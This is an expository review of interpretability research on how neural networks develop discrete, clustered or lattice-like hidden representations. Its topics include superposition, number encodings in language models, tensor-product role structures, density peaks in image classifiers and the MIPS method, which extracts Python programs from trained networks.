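In *Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds* (December 2025), Brandon, Chadwick and Pellegrino studied networks with continuous inputs but discrete correct answers. Each input consists of two angles, which the network receives as cosines and sines. Each angle represents a bit, which is 1 if the angle is between 0 and 180 degrees and 0 otherwise. The network has to compute AND, OR or XOR of the two bits. XOR is 1 if exactly one bit is 1, so the correct answer for 60 and 200 degrees, which give the bits 1 and 0, is 1.

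Brandon and colleagues measured how far the hidden state moves when an angle changes slightly. In the first hidden layer, it moved a lot near 0 and 180 degrees and very little elsewhere. A unit that computes tanh(3 sin θ), where 3 is a weight invented for illustration, behaves this way. Between −10 and 10 degrees its value rises from −0.48 to 0.48, but between 60 and 90 degrees it rises only from 0.989 to 0.995. Angles well inside the same half of the circle therefore give nearly the same value, so the unit's output is nearly binary.

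At the output, the sensitivity followed the logical function instead. For AND, moving the first angle across 0 degrees changes the answer only if the second bit is 1. The results were similar when the inputs were points on a plane rather than pairs of angles. The network therefore discretises first and applies logic afterwards. But the task does not require separate stages. A network with one hidden layer did about as well on XOR as one with two, although its hidden layer mixed the two steps.

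Two effects contribute to the discretisation. The first is that the hidden state does not depend on the cosines, so angles with the same sine, such as 60 and 120 degrees, produce the same hidden state. Brandon and colleagues showed mathematically that the discrete AND task is sufficient to cause this merging, even in a linear network, which has no activation function. Over all inputs, the product of the correct answer and a sine averages 1/(2π), or about 0.16, while the product of the correct answer and a cosine averages zero because positive and negative cosines cancel over the half circle. Training therefore strengthens the weights on the sines and leaves those on the cosines unchanged.

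The second effect, which makes 60 and 90 degrees nearly indistinguishable, can't occur in a linear network. The roles of the task and of tanh are harder to separate here, because Brandon and colleagues did not run the natural control, training the same tanh networks to give continuous answers. Bird's autoencoders also suggest that elementwise tanh can create structure without a discrete task. Initial weight scale mattered too, since networks that started with large weights kept nearly random projections of the inputs and failed on a region left out of training.

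Adding random errors to the angles during training made the hidden layer less discrete. If an angle that appears to be 5 degrees could really be −5 degrees, the best answer near the boundary is a probability, and the network has to retain how close the angle is to the boundary to calculate it.

### Noise between sender and receiver

Noise can have the opposite effect when it disturbs a signal that one part of a network sends to another. Suppose a sender can transmit any number from −5 to 5, and the channel adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2. The sender transmits one of two equally likely messages, and the receiver uses the sign of the number it receives to guess which message was sent.

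| Signals | Wrong guesses |
| --- | --- |
| −1 and 1 | 31% |
| −3 and 3 | 7% |
| −5 and 5 | 0.6% |

Moving the signals apart reduces the errors, so training pushes them to the two ends of the range. Without noise, −0.01 and 0.01 would work just as well, so there would be no such pressure.

The sender could also add a third signal at 0. With three equally likely messages, 14% of guesses would be wrong, and each transmission would convey about 0.94 bits, slightly less than with two signals. In a related theorem, Smith proved that the most informative signals for a Gaussian channel with a limited range take separate values instead of filling the range. If the range is small enough, the best choice is two equally likely values at its ends. *The Capacity Achieving Distribution for the Amplitude Constrained Additive Gaussian Channel* (2019) develops this theorem further.

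Binary signals can be more accurate than graded ones even when the message is continuous. Suppose a sender must convey a number u, equally likely to be anywhere from −1 to 1, over a noisy channel. If the sender transmits 5u, the receiver's best estimate of u has an average squared error of about 0.10. If the sender transmits only the sign of u, as −5 or 5, the error is about 0.09. When the standard deviation of the noise is halved, the graded signal becomes the better one, with an error of about 0.03 compared with 0.08 for the binary signal. A binary code is therefore more accurate for such a number only if the noise is strong relative to the available range.

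In *Semantic Hashing* (2007), Salakhutdinov and Hinton used noise to make a network produce binary codes for documents. The codes serve as memory addresses, so a computer can find similar documents by looking up nearby addresses. Their autoencoder compressed a document's word counts into a code of, for example, 128 numbers between 0 and 1. During the final stage of training, they added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 4 to the input of each code unit, before an S-shaped logistic function converted that input into one of these numbers.

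After the final training stage, which added noise, most code values were close to 0 or 1. Salakhutdinov and Hinton also tried penalising intermediate values, but noise worked better. Their published histograms compare the codes before and after the final stage, rather than with and without noise. An earlier stage had treated the code units as random bits, which also pushed their values towards 0 or 1.

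Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016) made a more direct comparison in *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They trained networks to cooperate on a riddle in which prisoners visit a room one at a time, in random order. Each visitor can leave a light on or off for the next, and someone has to announce when everyone has visited. During training, the state of the light was a continuous number, to which they added noise before applying a logistic function. After training, they set the light to "on" if the number was positive and "off" otherwise.

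Without noise, the networks learned messages centred in the middle of the range. With noise, the messages split into two groups. The logistic function contributes to this split by making the ends of the range less sensitive to noise. At 0, an error of 2 changes the output from 0.5 to 0.12 or 0.88, but at 5 the same error keeps the output between 0.95 and 0.999. The function also limits the range. With an unlimited range, a sender could overcome the noise by using larger numbers instead of limiting itself to two signals.

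Foerster and colleagues calculated that only two signals can be reliably distinguished once the standard deviation of the noise exceeds 2. The amount of noise needed to make a network's signals discrete also depends on the task. If sending more than one bit brings no extra reward, a little noise is enough, because intermediate values then offer no advantage.

Noise in a channel of limited range was thus enough to produce binary messages in the riddle. Discrete structure can also form without added noise, as it did when states merged in van Rossem and Saxe's parity networks. *An Analysis of Discretization Methods for Communication Learning with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) later found that no method of making messages discrete was best in every environment, though Foerster and colleagues' noisy unit was among the three most consistent. This supports the unit's practical value,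 but the study compared how well agents performed and did not test why their messages became binary.

### Sparsity and limited width

A hidden layer may have fewer dimensions than the input has properties worth storing. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied this problem with artificial data. Each input lists the values of n features, which stand for properties such as the presence of a dog's snout in a picture. A feature is zero with a fixed probability, called its sparsity, and otherwise has a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the n values into m hidden numbers and then reconstructs them:

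h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of the matrix W is the direction in which the network stores one feature. The vector b adds a constant to each output.

A model with two features and one hidden number can have W = (1, −1) and b = 0. The input (0.7, 0) gives h = 0.7. Multiplying by Wᵀ gives (0.7, −0.7), and the ReLU turns the negative number into zero, so the reconstruction is exact. The reconstruction of (0, 0.4) is also exact. The features interfere only when both are active. For example, (0.7, 0.4) gives h = 0.3, and the reconstruction is (0.3, 0).

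If each of two features is active with probability p, storing both in opposite directions gives an average squared error of p²/3. Storing one perfectly and always guessing the average value of the other gives an error of p/3 − p²/4. At p = 0.1, these errors are 0.003 and 0.031. The two errors are equal at p = 4/7, where the better arrangement changes abruptly, although the lowest achievable error changes continuously.

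Elhage and colleagues use the term superposition for storing more features than a network has dimensions. In their model, superposition required both sparse features and a ReLU. A linear version with m dimensions stored only the m most important features, however sparse the features were. The ReLU network did the same when every feature was always active.

The network had two dimensions in which to represent five features of unequal importance. When the features were dense, it represented two of them at right angles and did not represent the other three. At 80% sparsity, it represented four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it arranged all five as a pentagon.

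Elhage and colleagues then trained networks to store up to 400 equally important features in 30 dimensions. They defined the share of a dimension that feature i receives as

Dᵢ = |Wᵢ|² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

where Wᵢ is the feature's column and Ŵᵢ is the same vector scaled to length 1. The sum measures how strongly all the features, including i itself, activate that direction. In an opposite pair, the share is 1/(1 + 1), or one half. As the researchers varied the sparsity, the shares gathered at a few fractions, which correspond to polytopes (the general term for shapes such as polygons and polyhedra):

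| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Share per feature |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

A network with 30 dimensions can contain many of these small shapes at right angles to one another, so features in different shapes do not interfere.

Another experiment changed the sparsity of one of five features arranged in a pentagon. As that feature became rarer, the pentagon stretched smoothly. When it was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best solution jumped to two pairs of opposite features and dropped the rare one. Gradient descent often got stuck in the worse arrangement, so the researchers trained each network several times and kept the result with the lowest loss. Jumps also occurred within a single training run, when features suddenly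 switched from one share of a dimension to another and the loss dropped.

The corners of these shapes mark the directions of features, not individual hidden states. A feature's value varies continuously along its direction, so inputs with one active feature form spokes, much like Bird's beams. The hidden layer has no activation function, and rotating the whole arrangement leaves the outputs unchanged.

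When Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to the hidden layer, the features lined up with units. With ten features, five units and high sparsity, the best of 1,000 trained networks represented each feature with a different pair of units. Five units form ten pairs, so the network used every pair. The result fits Bird's finding that elementwise functions favour particular directions.

Bird suggests that these shapes are determined mainly by the activation function's symmetry, not the trade-off between storage and interference. On the same photographs, Bird's autoencoders tended to produce beams at right angles first with tanh, but went straight to opposite directions with Leaky-ReLU. In Elhage and colleagues' experiments, however, changing the sparsity alone changed the shape, so both sparsity and the activation function matter.

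Elhage and colleagues wrote that the geometry seemed "too elegant to be true" and might be partly peculiar to their toy model. Later work on the same model suggests that the geometry depends on scale. In *Emergent phases of superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) trained networks on 10,000 equally important features, of which about 50 were active at a time. Narrow networks stored some features with nearly equal strength and hardly stored the rest, although all the features had the same statistics. Wider networks stored more features, and sufficiently wide ones stored all of them.

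The width at which this happens grows roughly in proportion to E ln(n/E), where n is the total number of features and E is the average number active. For 50 active features out of 10,000, the width is about 265 times an unknown constant of moderate size. This transition is continuous in the number of features stored, unlike the jump from a pentagon to two pairs.

Guo and colleagues reproduced these trends with a theory that treats interference between stored features as random noise and does not rely on regular polytopes. They associate regular polytopes with networks that have only a few dimensions and a few active features. A wide network leaves much less room for distinctive shapes, because if 10,000 directions spread as evenly as possible through 500 dimensions, a typical pair is only about 2.5 degrees from a right angle. Sparsity, a ReLU and limited width are therefore enough to produce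 regular polytopes in small models, but not at every scale.

### Wiring cost

Connections in brains take up space and use energy, but artificial networks usually have no penalty for adding connections. In *The Evolutionary Origins of Modularity*, Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) tested whether penalizing connections produces modules. They evolved small networks through mutation and selection instead of training them by gradient descent. Each network received eight pixels, four on the left and four on the right, and had to decide whether both sides contained a target pattern.

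One group of networks evolved under selection for accuracy alone, and another under selection for both accuracy and low connection cost. The second group became much more modular, often with separate modules for the left and right sides. Selection for low connection cost was therefore sufficient to produce modules on this task, which splits naturally into two parts. It is not necessary, because Kashtan and Alon had already evolved modular networks in 2005 by repeatedly switching between goals that shared subproblems.

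Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023) used a similar penalty with gradient descent in *Seeing Is Believing*, which introduced brain-inspired modular training. They gave each unit a position in space and penalized each weight in proportion to its absolute size, with a larger penalty when the units it connects are farther apart. They also let units in the same layer swap places, together with their weights, when this shortened the connections. Swapping does not change what the network computes, but it helps training escape poor layouts. When the task was to compute two formulas with no inputs in common, the trained network separated into two parts.

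A penalty of this kind can remove a weak connection completely. Suppose the penalty is 0.01 times the weight's absolute size times the connection's length. A connection of length 1 remains only if strengthening it would lower the rest of the loss by more than 0.01 per unit of weight. For a connection of length 5, the reduction must exceed 0.05. Ordinary weight decay becomes weaker as a weight shrinks, so it tends to leave small connections in place.

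The distance term also makes modules easier to see, because connected units end up close together in a diagram, but a network's modularity depends on its connections rather than on where its units are drawn. A penalty on absolute weight size alone can also remove connections between two independent calculations. Isolating the effect of distance would require comparing networks with the same number of remaining connections and measuring their modularity without using the units' positions.

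## Measurements in large language and vision models

The networks discussed so far were small, and most learned a task with a simple rule. Large language models learn from natural text and image classifiers learn from photographs, so researchers cannot list in advance the states a correct program would need. Instead, they usually propose a structure, fit it to the hidden states and measure how well the fit works.

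Researchers often use probes, which are small classifiers or formulas trained to read a variable, such as a number's last digit, from a hidden state. An accurate probe shows that the hidden state contains the variable, but not that the hidden states are discrete. For example, if a hidden state is a single number that varies smoothly between 0 and 10, a probe can read off a digit perfectly by rounding down, even though there are no gaps between the states. To show that the states are discrete, researchers need to find groups of states separated by gaps much wider than the scatter within each group.

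Text also has some discreteness. Language models split it into tokens, which can be words, parts of words or numbers, and each token starts with a fixed vector. Llama 3, a family of models from Meta, has one token for every integer from 0 to 999, so it would start with 1,000 number vectors even without training. Measurements are informative when they show how training arranges these vectors and how they change in later layers, where the surrounding text also affects them.

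### One circle per digit

Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, examined the errors Llama 3 8B made when adding seven numbers. Most of its wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. If the right answer was 833, for example, a wrong answer was more likely to be 823 or 633 than 834. A model that stored the total as a noisy position along a line would mostly be off by small amounts.

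They then trained a probe for each decimal digit, both in Llama and in Mistral 7B, a model of similar size that has a separate token for each digit. Each probe is a matrix P with two rows. For a number with the digit t in the relevant place, it should turn the hidden state h into a point on a circle:

Ph ≈ (cos 36t°, sin 36t°)

On 200 held-out numbers, the probes identified every digit correctly 91% of the time in Llama and 92% in Mistral, averaged over most layers. Accuracy was below 20% for similar probes in most other bases, and below 1% for a probe that used a single circle with 2,000 positions.

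To test whether Llama uses these circles, Levy and Geva gave it prompts such as "375 + 0 =" and moved the hidden state to the opposite side of one digit's circle. This should add 5 to that digit, modulo 10, so changing the tens digit should turn 375 into 325. The model gave exactly the intended number only 10% to 15% of the time, depending on the digit, although about half of its answers were close. A comparable intervention along a straight line succeeded less than 1% of the time. The circles therefore affect the output, but they do not fully explain how the model stores numbers.

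High probe accuracy also does not show that only ten positions on each circle are occupied. If each number a from 0 to 99 sat at 3.6a degrees on a smooth circle, subtracting 16.2 degrees and rounding to the nearest multiple of 36 degrees would always give the position of the tens digit. For example, 39 moves to 124.2 degrees, which rounds to 108 (the position of 3), while 40 moves to 127.8 degrees, which rounds to 144 (the position of 4). Half a turn around this circle also adds 5 to the tens digit, so the intervention cannot distinguish the two arrangements either. But on the smooth circle, numbers ending in 9 or 0 fall only 1.8 degrees from a rounding boundary, so tens-digit errors concentrated on those numbers would point to a smooth circle.

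### A line and four circles

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, proposed a smooth description. They studied three models, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Their formula for the hidden state of the number a is

h = C·B(a), where B(a) = (a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100).

The matrix C converts these nine values into a full hidden state. The shape is called a helix because a line combined with a circle makes a spiral. The numbers 37 and 47 have the same positions on the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10, so only the line and the period-100 circle separate them.

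To test the formula in GPT-J, they replaced a hidden state in the middle of a calculation. For example, they could run the model on 52 + 21, replace the hidden state for 52 with the one that the formula gives for 37, and measure how much the score of the answer 58 rises. They compared the helix with the real hidden state for 37 and with a version of that state that keeps only the nine directions of greatest variation. The results in the best layer for five of their six tasks were:

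| Task | Real hidden state | Helix | Nine main directions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 |
| 1.5 × a | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 |

The helix reproduces 86% of the effect for addition and 95% for subtraction. It does worse than the nine generic directions on the last three tasks, so the hidden states contain some number structure that the helix does not capture.

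Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the models add numbers using the clock method known from small networks. In GPT-J, attention steps copy the helices for a and b to the last position. Feed-forward steps in layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for a + b, which later layers turn into the answer. The researchers could not isolate the step that would multiply the sines and cosines. The helix for the sum also had a weaker effect in Llama than in the other models.

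A helix is not a point lattice, because the step from one number to the next keeps changing direction. On a circle of radius 1 with period 10, going from 0 to 1 adds (−0.19, 0.59), while going from 5 to 6 adds (0.19, −0.59). Adding 10 returns to the same point on each of the three circles with shorter periods, so the numbers 7, 17, 27 and so on would be evenly spaced along a line if the period-100 circle didn't bend it. GPT-J's number vectors also change abruptly at 100, where numbers gain a third digit, whereas a lattice would continue with the same steps.

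### Rough size and exact remainder

The model seems to use long periods to estimate the size of a sum and short periods to find its remainder. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2-XL, an older language model, to add numbers up to 260 with 99.7% accuracy. For 15 + 93, some layers raised the scores of all numbers near 108, while others raised the scores of all numbers with the same remainder as 108 when divided by a small number, such as all even numbers when dividing by 2. If the estimate is off by less than 5 and the last digit is 8, the answer must be 108.

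They then removed either the low frequencies (periods longer than about 10) or the high ones from the outputs of the attention steps, the feed-forward steps or both. The model's accuracy fell to:

| Removed | From attention | From feed-forward | From both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low frequencies | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| High frequencies | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

The model's answers tended to be off by 10, 50 or 100 without low frequencies in the feed-forward steps, and were off by less than 6 without high frequencies in the attention steps. Both patterns fit the proposed division of labour between the two kinds of step.

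The short-period waves came from earlier training on text. The same network trained only on addition had none and was 94.4% accurate. A smaller version, GPT-2-small, reached 54% accuracy when it started from random weights, but 100% when Zhou and colleagues gave it number vectors from a pre-trained model and kept them fixed.

### Waves without separate groups

Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) proved in *Convergent Evolution* that a strong wave in the number vectors does not guarantee that the numbers fall into separate groups by remainder. For example, if each number n has a single coordinate of 0.25n, plus 0.75 when n is odd, the numbers 0 to 5 are at 0, 1, 0.5, 1.5, 1 and 2. This zigzag contains a strong wave of period 2, but the numbers 1 and 4 are at the same point, and no cut-off separates the odd numbers from the even ones. The groups are separate only if the differences between them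 are large compared with the scatter within them.

Fu and colleagues trained networks of about 300 million weights on text and used a linear probe to read each number's last digit from its vector. They scored the probe from 0 (chance) to 100 (perfect):

| Network and training text | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Transformer, ordinary text | 85 |
| Transformer, at most one number per sequence | 45 |
| Transformer, sequences of two tokens | 41 |
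| Transformer, numbers swapped between texts | 29 |
| Transformer, every number replaced at random | Chance |
| LSTM, ordinary text | Chance |

All six networks had clear peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10. The random replacements kept only how often each number appears overall, so these frequencies are enough to produce the peaks. For example, writers use round numbers more often than neighbouring ones. Separate groups depend on more, including which words and numbers appear together and how the network is designed. Adding connections that let information skip layers enabled the LSTM to learn these groups.

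Fu and colleagues list the studies by Nanda and colleagues and by Zhou and colleagues among those that inferred remainders from frequency peaks. But both studies also removed frequencies and measured the effect on the model's answers, so their conclusions do not depend only on the peaks.

Transformers can also learn separate groups from arithmetic alone, as Fu and colleagues found by training models only on addition. When the numbers had up to nine digits, the models processed them as three-digit tokens, so each token of the answer was a sum modulo 1,000, plus any carry. These models learned nearly perfect groups for remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10. When every sum fitted into one token, no sum wrapped around and the probes' accuracy stayed near chance. Zhou and colleagues' sums also fitted into one token, which may explain why their network learned no short-period waves from addition alone.

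### Numbers in ordinary sentences

Most of these experiments used bare numbers or short arithmetic prompts. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) instead used hidden states from sentences about subjects such as medicine and cooking. Its probe gives each of 100 features its own sine wave over the numbers 0 to 999 and adds the waves to score every possible number. Across six models, the probe identified numbers absent from its training with over 90% accuracy in most layers, mainly excepting the first and last. Probes trained on artificial arithmetic prompts did not transfer well to ordinary sentences, but probes trained on ordinary sentences worked on the arithmetic prompts.

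This is good evidence that the periodic structure survives in context. It is weaker evidence of clusters, because a probe could be just as accurate if there were no gaps between the regions that hidden states for neighbouring numbers occupy.

Štefánik and colleagues also used the waves to correct wrong answers. They moved the hidden state towards the pattern for the right answer, which fixed up to 30% of multiplication errors and 42% of division errors. The method requires knowing the right answer and choosing the best strength for each layer, so its value is as a test of whether the waves affect the output.

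The output vocabulary does not fully explain the arrangement of the numbers. A model that is about to print a digit needs a hidden state that favours one digit token over the others, and this alone could produce the structure. However, *Beyond the Readout* (2026) removed the directions that separate the digit tokens, and the arrangement remained.

*Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) found that a model trained to multiply represents the ten digits as the corners of a pentagonal prism. One direction separates the even digits from the odd ones, which lie on opposite pentagonal faces, and the digit n sits at 72n degrees around its face. For example, 3 and 8 share an angle but lie on opposite faces. A digit's position therefore encodes its remainders modulo 2 and modulo 5, which together identify it.

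*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) found a helix-like curve in Llama 3.1 8B for a running count of characters, which helps the model decide where to break a line. The curve came from averaging all the hidden states with the same count, which hides their scatter. For individual hidden states, the closest match to an ideal helix explained 93% of the variance, but only after the researchers trained the model to match that helix.

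### Words and their positions

A hidden state for a sentence has to record which word is where. If a model only added up word vectors, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would give the same total. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested whether networks solve this problem with a structure that Smolensky, one of the team, introduced in 1987. It pairs each item, or filler, with a position, or role:

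h = W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

Here fᵢ is the vector for a filler and rᵢ is the vector for its role. The tensor product ⊗ multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the other, which gives a matrix. W and b convert the sum of these matrices into a vector of the right size.

Suppose "cats" is (2, 1), "dogs" is (1, 3), the subject role is (1, 0) and the object role is (0, 1). For "cats chase dogs", leaving out the verb, the outer product of "cats" and the subject role is a matrix with rows (2, 0) and (1, 0), and the outer product of "dogs" and the object role has rows (0, 1) and (0, 3). Their sum has rows (2, 1) and (1, 3). The sum for "dogs chase cats" has rows (1, 2) and (3, 1), so the two sentences have different representations. Adding only the word vectors gives (3, 4) for both.

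Replacing one filler changes h by the same vector whatever the other fillers are, as in the parallelogram for two stored bits. The encodings have the lattice form Ak + b, with one column of A for each possible filler–role pair. But each entry of k is 1 if the pair is present and 0 if it is not, so there are only two positions along each step, too few to show even spacing.

The team's method, DISCOVER, adjusts the filler vectors, the role vectors, W and b until the formula reproduces a network's hidden states as closely as possible. It then gives the rest of the network the vectors the formula produces in place of the real hidden states. The score is the share of test examples on which the network still produces a completely correct answer.

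McCoy and colleagues first trained small networks to copy, reverse or interleave lists of up to six letters. They used four designs, including GRUs and transformers, and trained ten networks for each combination of design and task. For the letter M in the list Q M Z C, they tried these roles:

| Role scheme | Role of M | Score for GRUs that reverse lists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bidirectional | One letter before it, two after | At least 99.98% |
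| Right to left | Third from the end | Nearly as high |
| Left to right | Second | Poor |
| Neighbours | Between Q and Z | Lower than bidirectional |
| No positions | The same for every letter | Poor |

With bidirectional roles, the average score was 0.973 for one of the 12 combinations and above 0.99 for the other 11. The neighbour scheme always did worse, although it has 729 possible roles and the bidirectional scheme has 21, so a large number of adjustable values does not guarantee success. The scheme without positions also worked well for networks that sorted letters alphabetically, a task in which the original order is irrelevant.

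The team then studied seven language models: Gemma-3-27b, GPT-2-XL, GPT-OSS-20b, Pythia-12b, Qwen3-14b, OLMo-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8b. They analysed the hidden state at the full stop after a list or sentence, which can contain information about all the words before it. A separately trained decoder reconstructed those words from the hidden state. For simple subject–verb–object sentences, the decoder was always correct when given the formula's vectors. For more complex sentences, bidirectional roles worked better than grammatical ones, which suggests that these hidden states mainly encode word order.

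On the complex sentences, the decoder often did better with the formula's vectors than with the real hidden states it was trained on. In the middle layer of GPT-OSS, its accuracy was 96% with the formula's vectors and 71% with the hidden states. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the language model only approximates the symbolic structure, and that the formula removes the noise. Because it corrects errors, the formula is not a faithful description of the hidden states. The decoder is also a new network, so this experiment does not show that the language models themselves use the structure.

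The team replaced GPT-OSS's hidden states for the varying parts of the input, in every layer, while the model performed six tasks: arithmetic, logical syllogisms, predicting the output of short Python programs, and three ways of rewriting English sentences. The most successful roles described both an earlier word's position in the task and the position of the token whose hidden state contained that word. With these roles, accuracy was at most 2.4 percentage points below GPT-OSS's own. The test measures only accuracy, so on syllogisms, where GPT-OSS is right 76% of the time, a similar score does not show that the formula leads to the same mistakes.

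The formula also allows precise edits. To replace one filler with another, McCoy and colleagues subtract the old pair and add the new one:

h′ = h − W(f_old ⊗ r) + W(f_new ⊗ r)

Editing a model's hidden states to turn the 3 in −2 + 3 × −4 into an 8 should change its answer from −14 to −34, and edits of this kind worked 97.8% of the time. Edits that moved an adjective from the object to the subject worked 98% of the time. Across 31 types of edit in GPT-OSS, the average success rate was 90.3%. Changing a word usually required editing only that word's hidden states, but moving a word worked much less well without also editing other words' hidden states, so information about structure is spread across the sentence.

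The formula could still amount to a long list of unrelated vectors, one for "cats as subject", another for "cats as object" and so on. To check, the team withheld some pairs when fitting it. If the vectors were unrelated, the formula would match n unfamiliar items to their n places only by chance, with probability 1/n!, or one in six for three items. It did much better than this for nearly all the networks, but not for GPT-OSS on arithmetic.

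McCoy and colleagues point out that the experimenter must supply the roles, and that a successful formula may contain more structure than the network does. For example, bidirectional roles can reproduce left-to-right roles, so they would also fit a network that uses only left-to-right positions. The fillers are also discrete already, because they are words, letters and numbers in the input. The edits are strong evidence that later layers use separable parts of the hidden state, but the scores do not measure how tightly the real hidden states cluster around the formula's points.

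### An order lattice of concepts

Xiong's order lattice treats an object as having a discrete attribute, such as "can fly", if its continuous vector passes a cut-off along that attribute's direction. The lattice orders sets of objects by inclusion. For example, the things that can both fly and hunt are a subset of the things that can fly.

Xiong tested this on five areas of WordNet, a database that arranges English concepts in a hierarchy. Another language model, GPT-4o, labelled which objects have which attributes. For animals and plants, the cut-offs recovered these labels in three language models with F1 scores of about 82% to 83%, compared with 45% to 48% for random directions. F1 combines the share of positive predictions that are right with the share of real positives found. For events, the scores were about 70% to 72%. A graded measure of inclusion recovered WordNet's order among animals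 with F1 scores of 72% to 77%.

The results are less convincing for combinations of concepts. For the least upper bound of "dog" and "wolf", the method's top suggestions included "predator" and "canine", which are reasonable. For the greatest lower bound of "horse" and "zebra", they included "pony" and "stallion". A pony is not a zebra, so it cannot be a lower bound of both, although Xiong presents these suggestions as successful refinements.

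The order lattice does not constrain the distances between objects, so these results are not evidence of evenly spaced states. With a cut-off of 0, objects at 0.2, 0.9 and 3.7 along the "can fly" direction all count as able to fly, and moving them anywhere else above 0 leaves the lattice unchanged. The positions of flying and non-flying objects can also overlap around the cut-off, and the imperfect scores show that some objects fall on the wrong side.

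### Density peaks in image classifiers

Image classifiers provide more direct evidence about hidden states. In *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks*, Doimo (2025) estimated the density of hidden states around each photograph's hidden state, and counted a density peak only if it stood out clearly from random fluctuations. The method finds peaks without using the photographs' labels, so their number and position are not set in advance.

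In ResNet152, a classifier with 152 layers, the hidden states formed a single broad peak at layer 34. By layer 97 there were two peaks, one for animals and one for objects, and peaks for the final classes appeared around layer 140. The largest changes happened in a few layers near the output. In a Vision Transformer, the peaks formed more gradually, starting in the middle layers.

The labels used in training probably account for much of this. In Image GPT, which learned to generate images without labels, the peaks did not correspond to the classes, although nearby hidden states in the middle layers often belonged to the same class. The peaks in the networks trained with labels also resemble neural collapse.

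These peaks show discreteness in the hidden states, but only in a weak sense, because states can still fall between two peaks. They also do not show that the network ignores the variation within a peak. DISCOVER, by contrast, tests whether later layers can use a simplified hidden state, but not whether the real states form clusters. One could combine the two tests by moving each hidden state in ResNet152 to the centre of its peak and checking whether the remaining layers still give the same answer.

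## Turning the lattice in a recurrent network into a Python program

Researchers have replaced some very small recurrent networks entirely with programs. MIPS (mechanistic-interpretability-based program synthesis) trains a network on examples of a task, then extracts what the network has learned and writes it as a Python program, with no human inspection at any stage. Michaud and colleagues released a preprint on MIPS in February 2024 and published a revised version in *Entropy* on 2 December 2024, in which they call the method a proof of concept.

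Earlier methods of automaton extraction list a network's states one by one, which soon becomes impractical when the inputs are numbers. Suppose a network reads numbers from 0 to 99 and outputs the sum of the last two. It must distinguish 10,000 states, one for each pair of numbers, and a full transition table has a million entries. If the hidden states lie on a two-dimensional point lattice, two integers identify each state, and two short formulas can replace the table.

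MIPS works in five steps:

1. Search for a small network that solves the task.
2. Change the coordinates of the hidden states so that the weights become simpler.
3. Find clusters or a lattice in the hidden states, and label each state with bits or integers.
4. Write the network's update and output as lookup tables of these labels.
5. Find a short formula for each table, and put the formulas into a Python loop.

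### Searching for a small network

The update f and the output function g are small feed-forward networks with ReLU units. Five settings fix the network's size: the number of hidden values (up to 128), and the depth (up to three layers) and width (up to 256 units) of f and of g. MIPS ranks the roughly 75 million combinations by the depth of g, then the depth of f, then the number of hidden values, then the widths. Networks in which g has a single layer therefore rank first, and among those, networks in which f does too. A single layer makes the function linear apart from a constant.

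For each combination it tries, MIPS trains five networks from different random starts. If none reaches 100% accuracy on 65,536 test examples, it jumps to a combination further down the ranking. After the first success, it searches backwards for a simpler network that also works.

The search skips most combinations, so it can miss the simplest network. For the task of computing the absolute difference between the last two numbers, it found a network with a linear f and a two-layer g. A network with a linear g and four ReLU units in f could compute the same function, and MIPS would rank it as simpler.

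### Choosing simpler coordinates

The weights of the network that MIPS finds usually look random, even when the algorithm is simple. Take this invented network with hidden values a and b, which both start at 0:

a′ = a − b + 2x

b′ = a − b + x

output = b′

The inputs 3, 5 and 2 lead to the hidden states (6, 3), (13, 8) and (9, 7), so the outputs are 3, 8 and 7. The network is adding the last two inputs, but this is hard to see from the weights. It becomes obvious with the new coordinates c = a − b and p = 2b − a:

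c′ = x

p′ = c

output = c′ + p′

Here c is the current input and p is the previous one. In general, for any invertible matrix A, we can replace h with Ah in the update Wh + Vx + b without affecting any output if we also change W to AWA⁻¹, V to AV, b to Ab, and the output weights U to UA⁻¹.

MIPS uses this freedom by applying five "normalisers" in a fixed order. Whitening rescales the hidden space so that the states have the same average squared size in every direction, which makes the next step more numerically stable. The Jordan normal form then removes as many connections between hidden values as possible. In the example above it cannot remove them all, because p must get its value from c.

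The Toeplitz step simplifies how the input enters the update. For example, the Jordan form might give c′ = x and p′ = c + 3x. Replacing p with p − 3c removes the 3x and changes nothing else in the update. De-biasing moves constants from f to g if they affect only the output. Finally, quantisation rounds weights that are very close to integers. It is the only one of the five steps that alters what the network computes.

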